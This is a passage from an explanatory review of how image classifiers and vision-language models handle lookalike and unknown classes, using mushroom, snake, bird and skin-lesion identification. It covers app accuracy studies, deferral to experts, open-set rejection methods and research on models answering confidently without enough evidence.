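Other fields have the same difficulty. Doctors confirm a suspected melanoma by examining a tissue sample under a microscope. Biologists separate some North American ratsnakes largely by their DNA, and those snakes were the hardest to identify for the algorithm that Durso, Moorthy and colleagues (2021) tested in *Supervised Learning Computer Vision Benchmark for Snake Species Identification From Photographs*.

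A better model cannot make up for evidence that the photograph lacks. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality:

$$I(Y; f(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

A model's output cannot contain more information about the species than the photograph it was computed from. If a photograph fits two species equally well, the model can only estimate how common each one is among such photographs. More training may improve that estimate, but it cannot show which species a particular specimen belongs to.

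A physical test adds information. Suppose a photograph leaves a 10% chance that a mushroom is a death cap and a 90% chance that it is a paddy straw mushroom, and that people report a pink spore print for 98% of paddy straw mushrooms and, by misreading the colour, for 1% of death caps. A pink print then lowers the chance of a death cap from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 880. With the earlier costs of 100,000 for eating a deadly species and 0.5 for refusing, the expected cost of eating the mushroom is still about 113. A second test of the same strength would lower it to 1.2 and a third to 0.01, so the forager would need three tests before eating had a lower expected cost than refusing. The tests would also have to fail independently, which is doubtful if one hurried person does all of them.

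Physical tests can miss outsiders as well. A pink spore print helps to rule out a death cap, but it doesn't show that the mushroom is safe, because some poisonous *Entoloma* species have pink spores. The person reading the print has to know which other species to consider.

The mathematical limit applies to the photograph, not to software in general. An app could ask for pictures of the underside and the base of the stem, or ask where the user is. Location helps a great deal with snakes. Of about 3,900 species, only about 125 live in any one place, according to Picek, Hrúz and colleagues in *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2022*, an account of a snake identification competition. When one team removed species that do not occur where the photograph was taken, its F1 score rose from 64.3% to 69.1%. This score combines missed and mistaken identifications, and here it gives every species equal weight.

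Experts can identify some dangerous mushrooms without a laboratory. During California's outbreak, state officials and mycologists used patients' photographs to identify the western destroying angel, a relative of the death cap, as the cause of five poisonings. But they already knew the patients were ill, and nobody was going to eat a mushroom because of their answer.

Experts disagree about which species are lookalikes. A toxicologist quoted in UC Davis Health's *What you need to know about wild mushroom poisoning* (2025) considers chanterelles fairly easy to recognise and unlike poisonous varieties, but the Northern New England Poison Center warns people about jack-o'-lanterns as a lookalike. A person who can turn the mushroom over and check for true gills can identify it much more easily than an app that has only one picture of the cap.

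### Tests of identification apps

The most cited test is an Australian study, *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (Hodgson and colleagues, 2023). It used photographs of 78 specimens that people had sent to the Victorian Poisons Information Centre and Royal Botanic Gardens Victoria in 2020 and 2021. Three researchers independently tested each of three apps, and an expert mycologist confirmed the species. The table gives the share of specimens that each app identified correctly.

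| App | All specimens | Poisonous species | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

The 95% confidence interval for Picture Mushroom's 49% runs from 0 to 100%, so the ranking of the apps means little. The figures also include errors that would not lead anyone to eat the mushroom, such as mistaking one poisonous species for another.

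The death cap column is the most relevant to safety. Suppose ten of every 100 mushrooms that users photograph are death caps, and an app recognises six of them without raising any false alarms. Four death caps remain among the other 94 mushrooms, so the risk for a mushroom the app doesn't flag has fallen only from 10% to 4.3%. A warning from this app would be worth heeding, but a mushroom would not be safe just because the app gave no warning. Hodgson and colleagues likewise conclude that the apps alone are not reliable enough to rule out a poisonous species.

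A later study in the journal *npj Science of Food* tested 12 tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. According to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* in the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times, the best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. Accuracy fell sharply when the mushroom was partly hidden by undergrowth, poorly lit, cleaned for cooking, or still at the button stage. The last two conditions are especially worrying, because people photograph mushrooms in the kitchen and young death caps resemble edible button mushrooms.

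Snake apps can be worse. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management of Snakebite Envenoming* (2026) reviewed 41 apps and websites that offered identification help. Thirteen claimed to use AI, and one of those advertised an accuracy of more than 100%. The reviewers tried three of the AI apps on 24 photographs. One returned no result for any of them. Another, Snake ID, got two right, found no snake in five, gave the wrong venomous species for seven and wrongly called ten snakes nonvenomous. This was a small exploratory test, but ten such errors in 24 attempts show that an app store listing doesn't guarantee that an app is safe to rely on.

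These tests don't show how much of the problem is missing evidence and how much is poor software. To find out, researchers would have to give experts the same photographs and nothing else. If the experts did much better, a better model could in principle match them. The spread between the best and worst of the 12 tools suggests that software accounts for a good part of the problem, since they all had the same kind of evidence.

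Some foragers are more positive about apps. Merriwether, who writes about foraging, argues that apps are better suited to mushrooms than to plants, because an app has to recognise a plant at every stage from seedling to maturity, and even when insects have damaged it. The results for button mushrooms count against this, and even Merriwether would not fully trust the apps and would use them alongside other resources.

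### What health authorities advise

The French health and safety agency ANSES has advised against eating mushrooms that only a smartphone app has identified. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (2026), a toxicology review, cites this advice and similarly treats apps as educational aids that should not be used to decide whether a mushroom is edible or to rule out a poisoning. It also warns that false reassurance could delay treatment, which matters because death cap poisoning often causes no symptoms for the first six hours. ANSES's *Mushroom picking* (2025) reports about 500 poisonings in France between 1 July and early autumn of that year.

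In *CDPH Warns of Rising Illnesses from Ongoing Unseasonal Bloom of Poisonous Wild Mushrooms* (2026), the California Department of Public Health gave a broader warning, urging people not to pick or eat wild mushrooms at all. The state had 50 reported cases between November 2025 and late May 2026, with four deaths and four liver transplants, compared with fewer than five cases in a typical year. Neither the release nor the outbreak report by Brandecker and colleagues discusses apps, so the outbreak is not evidence that apps caused any of the poisonings.

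The California Poison Control System has warned about AI chat tools. Its San Francisco medical director, Craig Smollin, says in Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns* that AI assistants can explain what a substance is but "can't safely evaluate an exposure", and that the risk depends on age, weight, dose and timing. The system lists eating an unidentified wild mushroom as a reason to call its hotline.

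Poison centres see an unrepresentative sample of app use, because people whose apps were right have no reason to call. Hodgson and colleagues report an increase in poisonings after apps identified poisonous species as edible, but we can't work out the risk per use without knowing how many people used apps. The accuracy tests and the harm that a single mistake can do are stronger reasons for caution.

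### Learning to defer

A developer who accepts that people should make some of the decisions has to choose which ones. The simplest method is to pass on every photograph below a confidence threshold. Learning to defer also takes the person's abilities into account. If $M$ is the person's answer and $Y$ the true class, the system should hand over a photograph $x$ when

$$P(M = Y \mid x) > \max_k P(Y = k \mid x)$$

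The left side is the chance that the person would be right, and the right side is the chance that the model's best answer is right. If the model gives a 70% chance that a photograph shows a chanterelle, it should defer to a mycologist who is right about 90% of such photographs, but not to a volunteer who is right about 60% of them. With a fixed 80% confidence threshold, the model would defer in both cases.

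Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system. They add a "defer" option to the list of classes and use the loss

$$-\log p_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability given to the correct class, and the second term applies only when the expert's recorded answer $m$ was correct. Suppose the photograph has a 70% chance of showing a chanterelle and the mycologist is right 90% of the time. With enough data, the outputs approach 0.7/1.9 (0.37) for chanterelle and 0.9/1.9 (0.47) for "defer", so the system defers. With the volunteer, they approach 0.44 and 0.38, so the system answers.

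This rule counts all mistakes equally, which is dangerous when identifying mushrooms to eat. Suppose a photograph has a 1% chance of showing a poisonous species. An app that answers "edible" is right 99% of the time. A mycologist who wrongly rejects 3% of edible mushrooms and misses 5% of poisonous ones is right only 97% of the time, so the rule leaves the decision to the app. If we assign a loss of 100 to a poisoning, 1 to a missed meal and 0.5 to the mycologist's time, the expected loss is 1 for the app and about 0.58 for the mycologist. A safe system should compare expected losses instead of accuracies.

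Deferral does not solve the problem of lookalikes either. If the system learned only from listed species and gives a jack-o'-lantern 99% for chanterelle, it will not send the photograph to the mycologist. The developer could add photographs of outsiders together with the experts' answers. No listed class is correct for those photographs, so only the "defer" term applies, and training raises the probability of deferring whenever the expert was right. The system then learns from the outsiders in its training data, much as it would with an "other" class, and has the same difficulty with lookalikes that nobody included.

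The alternative is to send every question about edibility to a person, which removes the dependence on the model's confidence but takes a lot of labour. If an app received 10,000 such photographs a day and each took an expert two minutes, reviewing one day's photographs would take about 42 eight-hour working days.

### People make some of the same mistakes

Many of the people poisoned in California had foraged similar-looking mushrooms in other countries. They matched a new species to an edible one they knew well, as a closed-set classifier does. One man died after eating mushrooms that resembled ones he had eaten in Mexico. The California Department of Public Health's *Poisonous Wild Mushrooms* warns that even people who have picked mushrooms for years sometimes mistake poisonous species for safe ones.

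Doctors can also miss a rare poisoning. Brandecker and colleagues describe a 29-year-old man who ate 20 foraged mushrooms. An emergency department doctor diagnosed gastroenteritis and sent him home. He came back the next day and died four days later. Early symptoms look like an ordinary stomach illness, and blood tests may not yet show liver damage, so this doctor too may have lacked the decisive evidence.

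Comparisons of people with software at identifying snakes are not very conclusive. Durso and colleagues tested people and an algorithm on 45 species. Both easily recognised some, such as the boa constrictor, and routinely confused others, including plain green snakes and blotched brown ones. People did better than the algorithm on poor-quality images. A person is therefore more useful as a check when the photograph is bad than when two species look alike.

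The SnakeCLEF 2022 organisers prepared 150 test items to compare experts and novices with the competing programs. The best program identified 142 of the 150 snakes (94.67%), and eight teams scored around 90%. The organisers' overview gives no human scores and describes the exercise as groundwork for a future comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the experts beat the programs. The test also included only species from the 1,572 that the programs had been trained on. These are about 40% of the world's snake species, and the scores don't measure how well the programs would identify the rest.

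*Crowdsourcing snake identification with online communities of professional herpetologists and avocational snake enthusiasts* reports the results of an online challenge in which more than 1,000 people took part. The challenge used ten photographs of each of 100 species. The study concludes that a community of professionals and skilled amateurs could identify snakes with 69–90% accuracy in under two minutes. SnakeCLEF used different photographs and species, so we can't tell from the two sets of figures whether people or classifiers are better.

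A person who sees the software's answer first may not be an independent check. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without advice, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians which parts of a patient's X-ray had influenced the biased model hardly helped, and their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without advice.

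These were written cases, not real patients, and the advice concerned common conditions. Even so, the result is a serious problem for the idea that software can safely suggest while people decide. If an app confidently names a mushroom "chanterelle", someone might not go on to check the gills. One remedy is to have the person record an answer before seeing the app's. Another is to show several candidates. According to *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys of vascular plants in Alberta, Canada*, the plant app Flora Incognita returns no name if its best score is below 0.2 and more than one if the score is between 0.2 and 0.7.

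That still wouldn't help with a jack-o'-lantern that scores 0.99. A developer could instead attach a written warning to every "chanterelle" result to look for gills and a shared base. The warning requires no photographs of jack-o'-lanterns and does not depend on the confidence score, but someone has to know that the lookalike exists, and the user has to follow the instructions.

### When no expert is available

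A forager who is unsure about some mushrooms can throw them away. If someone has already eaten one, a poison centre can help by telephone. California's hotline is free, open day and night, and available in more than 200 languages. The state health department advises patients to bring any leftover mushroom to hospital in a paper bag, or photographs that show the cap, stem and underside. Science Friday describes a Facebook group in which more than 200 volunteer botanists and mycologists identify plants and mushrooms in emergencies.

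A remote expert with only a photograph lacks the same evidence an app does, but can ask what the mushroom smells like or request a picture of the stem's base. The expert can also say that the pictures are not good enough.

This help is least available where snakebite is most common. Picek and colleagues note that most expertise on snakes, and most photographs of them, come from rich countries with relatively few species. Remote parts of developing countries often have many dangerous snakes and nobody to identify them. If a clinic there always had to wait for an expert, it could end up with no identification at all, so the fair comparison is with what its staff would do without the software. The shortage of photographs from these places also makes the software less reliable there.

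## Do stronger models stop making confident mistakes on lookalikes?

When no expert is available, safety depends on how often the software is confidently wrong. If that happens less as models improve, a developer can keep a simple confidence threshold and swap in better models as they appear. Otherwise, dangerous lookalikes will keep passing the threshold, which strengthens the case for the other views.

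### Confident mistakes with a better encoder

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues tested this by taking only the outsiders to which the classifier gives a confidence of at least 0.9 and measuring the share that the system accepts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outsiders reach 0.9, and the system accepts 90 of those 200 and no others. The overall false acceptance rate is 9%, but the rate among confident cases is 45%.

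An encoder is the part of a network that turns a photograph into features. The comparison was between ResNet50, a standard older encoder, and DINOv2, a newer one that learned from images without labels. The known classes were 50 aircraft models from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and the unknown classes were 50 other aircraft models.

| Encoder | Score | Known aircraft named correctly and accepted | Confident outsiders accepted |
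|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Maximum softmax | 10.1% | 48.4% |
| DINOv2 | Maximum softmax | 49.5% | 86.9% |
| ResNet50 | Energy | 20.4% | 92.8% |
| DINOv2 | Energy | 66.7% | 98.2% |

With the better encoder, the classifier named far more known aircraft but also accepted a larger share of the outsiders it was confident about. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger features can increase the risk. Features that separate the known classes more cleanly also let the classifier assign higher probabilities, including to an outsider that falls near one of those classes.

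The comparison is weaker than it looks because each system used its default threshold. The two encoders may therefore have refused different shares of known aircraft, which could explain some of the rise. DINOv2 was also not especially strong at this task. Chen and colleagues left its features unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top, which correctly named at most about 78% of known aircraft before any refusals. Bahavan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on the same benchmark's aircraft and reached 81% to 86%.

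Those trained networks were also better than DINOv2 at ranking outsiders. Their AUROC with softmax was between 0.74 and 0.78 even on the hard aircraft, while DINOv2 scored 0.648 on easy and hard ones together. A newer general-purpose encoder may therefore be worse at rejecting unknown aircraft than an older network that has learned to tell aircraft apart. This fits the argument of Vaze and colleagues that accuracy on the known classes matters most.

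Birds are a better test because DINOv2 performed well on the known species. Its classifier identified at least 90% of them correctly, and softmax had an AUROC of 0.852. The system still accepted 16.3% of all outsiders and 44.2% of those with confidence above 0.9. Since it rejected some outsiders in that confident group, its threshold must have been higher than 0.9, so every outsider it accepted was also in the group. Dividing 16.3 by 44.2 therefore shows that the classifier gave about 37% of outsider birds a confidence above 0.9.

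### Checking the fit with the proposed class

Chen and colleagues' remedy, called EGUR-A, lets the classifier propose a class and then checks whether the photograph fits that class in particular. It needs no photographs of outsiders and no retraining of the encoder. The steps are:

1. Support: measure how far the photograph's features lie from the nearest training photographs of the proposed class. The limit differs by class, because some species vary more than others.
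2. Uniqueness: divide that distance by the corresponding distance for the closest other class. A ratio near 1 means that the other class fits about as well.
3. Local consistency: among the nearest training photographs of any class, find the share that belong to the proposed one.
4. Prototype advantage: compare the distance to the average of the proposed class with the distance to the nearest other class average.
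5. Turn each result into a strength between 0 and 1, and subtract the weakest from 1 to get the local risk.
6. Compute the residual, which ViM also uses, and scale it to a risk between 0 and 1.
7. Combine the two risks, and refuse if the total is above a threshold set on known photographs:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{local}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{residual}}$$

Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a jack-o'-lantern as a chanterelle with 99% confidence. The photograph's features are 8 away from the nearest training chanterelles, and the limit is 10, so the support strength is 1 − 8/10, or 0.2. The other three strengths are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. The local risk is 1 minus the weakest strength, or 0.8. If the residual risk is 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.8, the total risk is 0.70, which exceeds a threshold of 0.6, so the app refuses to classify the photograph. Averaging the four strengths would have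 given a local risk of 0.525 and a total of 0.48, and the app would have labeled the mushroom a chanterelle. Taking the minimum prevents a good result on one check from offsetting a bad result on another.

The weight $\alpha$ matters as much as the checks. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the same photograph would have a total risk of 0.40 and pass. EGUR-A sets the weight from known photographs alone. If the residual risk varies less across these photographs than the local risk does, each relative to its own average, $\alpha$ is 0.2. Otherwise, the method finds the weight at which it classifies the most known inputs correctly, then lowers that weight by 0.2. Chen and colleagues added this reduction because the method tended to accept too many confident outsiders without it, so results on outsiders did influence the design. They then tested the rule on a collection of cars they had not used to develop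 it, and it chose the best weight available.

To make the comparison fair, each method's threshold was set so that it refused the same share of known inputs as EGUR-A. The table gives the share of outsiders with confident predictions that each method accepted. The ImageNet test used 500 known classes and 49,000 images from classes that resemble them.

| Method | Birds (41% of known inputs refused) | Aircraft (70% refused) | ImageNet (24% refused) |
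|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 26.1% | 32.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy | 33.3% | 46.6% | 44.1% |
| ViM | 24.6% | 9.7% | 36.0% |
| EGUR-A | 19.8% | 7.1% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A did best on all three, but it also refused 41% of known birds, 70% of known aircraft and 24% of known ImageNet images. After refusals and wrong names, it correctly named only 27% of the known aircraft. A mushroom app that refused 70% of its listed mushrooms would protect users mainly by not answering, which would make it of little use. A developer can relax the threshold so that the app refuses fewer listed mushrooms, but it would then accept more outsiders.

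The checks on the proposed class also account for less of the gain than the method's description suggests. They clearly helped only with birds, where the residual alone let through 33.8% of confident outsiders, many more than the full method, EGUR-A. On aircraft and ImageNet, the residual alone let through 7.0% and 32.3%, slightly fewer than the full method. Many ImageNet classes overlap in the features, so a photograph's neighbours are less useful for judging whether it belongs.

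Like the simpler scores, EGUR-A cannot separate outsiders whose features overlap completely with those of a known class, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether the measure is fair to thresholds

Counting only confident cases puts softmax at a disadvantage because the measure selects outsiders by softmax confidence, the same number the softmax threshold uses. A system with a threshold of 0.95 accepts every outsider above 0.95, so its acceptance rate among those outsiders is 100% by definition. Chen and colleagues report that among outsiders with a softmax confidence of 0.99 or above, softmax accepted 71% of birds and 100% of both aircraft and ImageNet images, while EGUR-A accepted 30%, 3% and 47%. The two 100% figures mean only that the softmax thresholds were no higher than 0.99. ViM would also do badly if someone selected the outsiders that looked most familiar according to its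 own score.

The overall rates show a different pattern. Because every outsider that softmax accepted was a confident case, we can also use the published figures to calculate how many of each method's errors were confident. The numbers below are for 1,000 outsiders, at the same known rejection rates as before.

| Known classes | Softmax | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97 accepted, all confident | 129 accepted, about 91 confident | 116 accepted, about 73 confident |
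| Aircraft | 116 accepted, all confident | 78 accepted, about 35 confident | 88 accepted, about 25 confident |
| ImageNet | 241 accepted, all confident | 116 accepted, about 102 confident | 127 accepted, about 96 confident |

On birds, EGUR-A accepted more outsiders than plain softmax. Per 1,000 outsiders, it avoided about 24 of softmax's confident mistakes but made about 43 that softmax avoided. On aircraft and ImageNet, it beat softmax on both counts, but ViM accepted the fewest outsiders overall.

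Chen and colleagues defend their measure by pointing to screening systems that send doubtful cases to a person and let confident ones through, where a confident mistake does more harm because nobody checks it. That is a good reason to report the measure, but it doesn't apply to an app that shows its user only a name. The jack-o'-lantern is equally poisonous whether the hidden score was 0.6 or 0.99, so for that app the number of false acceptances, weighted by how dangerous each one is, matters more.

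Which method is better also depends on how many refusals a developer can tolerate. Across all thresholds, softmax ranked birds better than EGUR-A, with an AUROC of 0.852 against 0.806. But at a threshold that keeps 95% of known birds, softmax accepted 82% of outsiders, ViM 62% and EGUR-A 49%. A developer who can refuse only a few known birds therefore has a reason to prefer EGUR-A, even if they count confident mistakes no more heavily than other mistakes.

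### Training a network for finer distinctions

EGUR-A can't correct features that overlap. Bahavan and colleagues' SmoothOperator, published in October 2026, instead trains the network to keep its classes more compact, without using any outsiders in training. It changes a common technique called label smoothing, which sets training targets below complete certainty. With 100 bird species and a smoothing coefficient of 0.3, the target for a photograph is 0.703 for the correct species and 0.003 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0.

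Ordinary smoothing uses the same coefficient $\varepsilon$ for every photograph. SmoothOperator gives each one its own:

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1 + e^{|\alpha| u_i}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to the weight in EGUR-A) controls how much the coefficient varies. For birds, with their best base method, they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 and the size of $\alpha$ to 8. With these values, a clear photograph with $u_i$ at −0.9 gets a coefficient of 0.60. If the network gives the correct species and a wrong one equal probability, the coefficient is 0.30. If it gives the wrong species a probability 0.5 higher, the coefficient is only 0.01.

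In the training methods studied, less smoothing means a stronger pull towards the centre of the photograph's own class. Difficult photographs at the edge of a class are therefore pulled most strongly, and clear ones less so. This is meant to make classes tighter and leave more empty space between them, where photographs from outside the known classes can fall without landing among known examples. Classes became more compact in 11 of 12 comparisons and moved further apart in all 12.

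The effect on refusing outsiders was small. These are the AUROCs for SpHOR, the strongest of the four training methods they modified, with softmax as the score:

| Known classes | Outsiders | SpHOR alone | With SmoothOperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Easy | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| Birds | Hard | 0.722 | 0.726 |
| Aircraft | Easy | 0.844 | 0.846 |
| Aircraft | Hard | 0.780 | 0.779 |
| Cars | Easy | 0.903 | 0.909 |
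| Cars | Hard | 0.814 | 0.816 |

The gain on hard birds is about a twentieth of the remaining gap between easy and hard birds, and about as large as the variation between training runs. The paper's largest improvement, a relative gain of 4.7%, came with a weaker base method on hard aircraft, where a measure that combines naming known classes with rejecting outsiders rose from 0.645 to 0.675. With the same base method and score, the AUROC for hard cars fell from 0.796 to 0.786.

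Ordinary accuracy seems to matter more than this refinement. The networks in the table named about 77% of known birds correctly. Vaze and colleagues had earlier reported 86% for a plain classifier, and its AUROC on the hard birds was 0.793, higher than any in the newer paper. So people who favour thresholds are right that better classifiers tend to refuse better, at least on this benchmark. But even that classifier made many mistakes on the hard birds.

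### Models without a fixed list

General image-and-language models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini, answer questions about a photograph in ordinary words. They have no fixed list of classes, so they don't have to call a jack-o'-lantern mushroom a chanterelle. They could name it correctly or reply that the photograph isn't enough to tell.

Having no list helps only if the model can produce the right name, and many can't. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (November 2026) tested 18 models, including versions of InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. On average, they got the phylum right 72.5% of the time, the family 38.2%, the genus 24.7% and the species 12.3%. They could often pick the correct name out of four, but when they had to supply a common name without options, their average score was 3.9%.

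A model that gives open answers can also invent a species name, which a closed-set classifier cannot do. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (September 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL and one of Gemma3, all small enough to run on a wildlife camera. Between 5.9% and 9.6% of their answers were correctly formed names of species that do not exist. A user who looks up an invented name will find nothing, so this mistake is probably less dangerous than a wrong answer of "chanterelle".

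*RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, March 2026) is the closest test of whether models decline to name a species. It contains 3,253 photographs of birds whose species nobody can determine from the picture, because the view hides a key feature, the image is poor, or the species differ mainly in their song. These came from a website where naturalists discuss each other's sightings, and an expert checked some of them. For comparison, the test also includes 31,885 photographs of related birds that people had identified.

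Choosing from more than 3,400 species, GPT-5 correctly named 10.4% of the identifiable birds and Gemini 2.5 Pro named 12.7%. When Lawrence and colleagues used the models' uncertainty to separate the identifiable birds from the others, both models scored about 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The open models they tested, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B, did no better.

They also counted how often the open models declined in words. When asked plainly about the species, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined to name about 15% of the unidentifiable birds. An instruction to refuse if unsure raised this to 67%, though that figure doesn't measure how many identifiable birds it would also refuse. InternVL3-8B's rate ranged from roughly 3% to 23% depending on how the same question was worded, and Gemma 3 12B hardly ever declined, whatever the instruction. A developer who relies on such refusals therefore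 depends partly on the wording of the question.

When the models declined, the output usually cited image quality. It almost never cited the missing song, even for birds that people tell apart by song. Declining for the right reason requires knowing that two species look alike and what would tell them apart, which a forager also needs to know about chanterelles.

Models that were better at classification were not reliably better at refusal. In MetaCLIP, a family of models that match images to text, the largest model was the best at naming birds and the worst at separating out the unidentifiable ones. Across all ten models of this type, the correlation between the two abilities was 0.60, which was not statistically significant, though ten models are too few to rule out a real relationship. Telling the models which species live nearby greatly improved their naming but made the general models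 slightly worse at refusal.

### Medical images with the evidence removed

Tests of medical models often remove the evidence from a photograph that the model could otherwise diagnose. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (September 2026) covered the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B, a medical model, for a diagnosis. It declined in only 12% of cases and otherwise tended to diagnose basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the researchers told it to describe the image before deciding, it declined in 72%. The same model produced both results, so the 12% rate was not due only to an inability to detect that the lesion was missing.

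Offering "I don't know" as an answer isn't always enough either. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (October 2026), Hao and Floresca gave three models that option and told them to use it when they could not answer with confidence. MedGemma almost never used it on 10,015 skin images. It gave a confident correct diagnosis for about 33% of them, a confident wrong one for about 20%, and an uncertain one for the rest. These were clear images of listed conditions, so answering "I don't know" every time would have been no better. Ovis, a general model, almost did that on two other collections, choosing "I don't know" for 100% of eye photographs and 98.6% of radiology questions, but it never chose it on the skin images.

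Hao and Floresca then took cases that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently, and gradually blurred the images or added noise. Eventually, MedGemma gave confident correct answers no more often than it would have been right by always naming the most frequent condition. At that point, it still gave a diagnosis in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the image collection and the kind of damage.

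In the most extreme case, models make confident mistakes about images that don't exist. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models about images they never supplied. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding the kind of instructions testers commonly use raised this to 90–100% for most models. When asked about a missing photograph of a patient's skin, Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed melanoma. A failed upload could produce the same result in ordinary use.

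Newer models were not always better at recognizing that an image was missing. Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model could describe missing images more often than its predecessors did. In September 2025, *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* removed the images from diagnosis questions and found that only GPT-4o consistently declined to answer or chose "Unknown".

A lookalike differs from a missing image because it provides plenty of evidence, all of which seems to fit. Tests that remove the correct answer from a list of options are closer to the jack-o'-lantern case. *When No Answer Is Correct* (June 2026) did this with questions about everyday videos. Unless the question mentioned that the correct answer might be missing, nearly all the models failed to detect its absence, and their confidence in a wrong option was almost as high as it had been in the right one.

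In medicine, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (October 2026) included 18 written cases whose true diagnosis was not among the options. It notes that when a model spreads its probability over the options supplied, a forced answer can score highly simply because it is the least implausible. The same happens when a softmax classifier is given a mushroom outside its known classes. Adding "None of the above" need not make a model worse at cases whose diagnosis is listed. GPT-6 Sol answered 43 of those 52 cases correctly with the option and 40 without it.

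A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is cautious. In *An Exploratory Study*, a 2026 test with 16 urology images, Gemini declined every image with a content-policy message, while ChatGPT and Grok identified the type of scan in all of them. Gemini's refusals came from the service's rules, so they don't show whether it could recognise missing evidence.

Most of these image tests used models from 2025 or small open ones, and newer models may decline more often. The best recent evidence on lookalikes is from *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), though it measures wrong answers instead of refusals. *CaseScope* showed models several microscope images of a tissue sample and asked for one of ten diagnoses. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol and luna were right 57% to 78% of the time, while the 28 open models ranged from 10% to 51%.

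For 178 of the cases, the options included a condition that pathologists classically confuse with the true one. When the four stronger models got such a case wrong, they chose this lookalike 33% to 45% of the time, compared with an average of 27% for the open models. Errors spread evenly over the wrong options would have given 15%. The stronger models probably still chose the lookalike less often overall, because they made fewer errors. If a model is wrong in 22% of cases and 45% of those errors are lookalikes, it chooses the lookalike in about 10% of all cases. If a model is wrong in 70% of cases and 27% of those errors are lookalikes, it does so in about 19%.

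Better models therefore seem to eliminate careless mistakes faster than the mistakes pathologists also make. Zhang and colleagues always included the correct diagnosis among the options, so a model could avoid the lookalike by recognising the true condition. An app that lists only edible mushrooms can't do this when shown a jack-o'-lantern mushroom, because the correct answer isn't among its options.

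## Does training on some outsiders help with new ones? Evidence from skin images

Training on outsiders protects against new ones only if what the model learns applies beyond its training examples. Skin images are a good test of this. There are hundreds of skin conditions, and most are too rare for a classifier to learn as separate classes, so a skin app will keep receiving images of diseases outside its known classes.

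### The 2019 skin cancer challenge

In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) held a public competition to classify images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors use to examine moles. Sixty-four teams entered, and *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The organisers supplied 25,331 training images in eight categories. Three were cancers (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma), one was actinic keratosis, which can turn into cancer, and four were benign, including ordinary moles. Some of the 8,238 test images showed diagnoses missing from the training images, and the right answer for these was a ninth category, "not trained".

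Eighteen dermatologists classified some of the same test images. The table shows the share each group got right in four of the nine categories.

| Category | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Moles | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Not trained | 26% | 6% | 1% |

The three best algorithms beat the average dermatologist on melanomas, basal cell carcinomas and moles. But they almost never recognised a diagnosis they had not been trained on, and did worse at this than the average algorithm. The dermatologists also found this hard, though they had only a still image to work from.

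The scoring partly explains why the best algorithms were so poor at recognising the untrained images. Teams competed on balanced accuracy, the average of the scores in the nine categories, so the untrained images counted for only one ninth of the total. The winning algorithm scored 63.6% overall and recognised 1.6% of the untrained images, so it averaged about 71% on the other eight categories. A stricter refusal rule that caught another 20% of the untrained images but lowered accuracy by three percentage points in every known category would have reduced the overall score by about 0.5 points, a
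gain of 2.2 minus a loss of 2.7.

The winning team had nevertheless trained on outsiders, using images it had collected of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes. The outsiders in the test were largely different, mostly scars and inflammatory diseases such as eczema and psoriasis. This is only a weak warning that such training may not transfer to new kinds of outsiders, because it comes from a single entry in a competition that gave little reward for refusing.

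Other teams used a hierarchical method for selecting outliers, which placed fourth on ISIC's leaderboard, and a filter that screened images before classification, which placed 40th. On average, the top 25 algorithms recognised 11% of the images from untrained categories, about the same as guessing at random among nine categories.

### Needless biopsies and missed cancers

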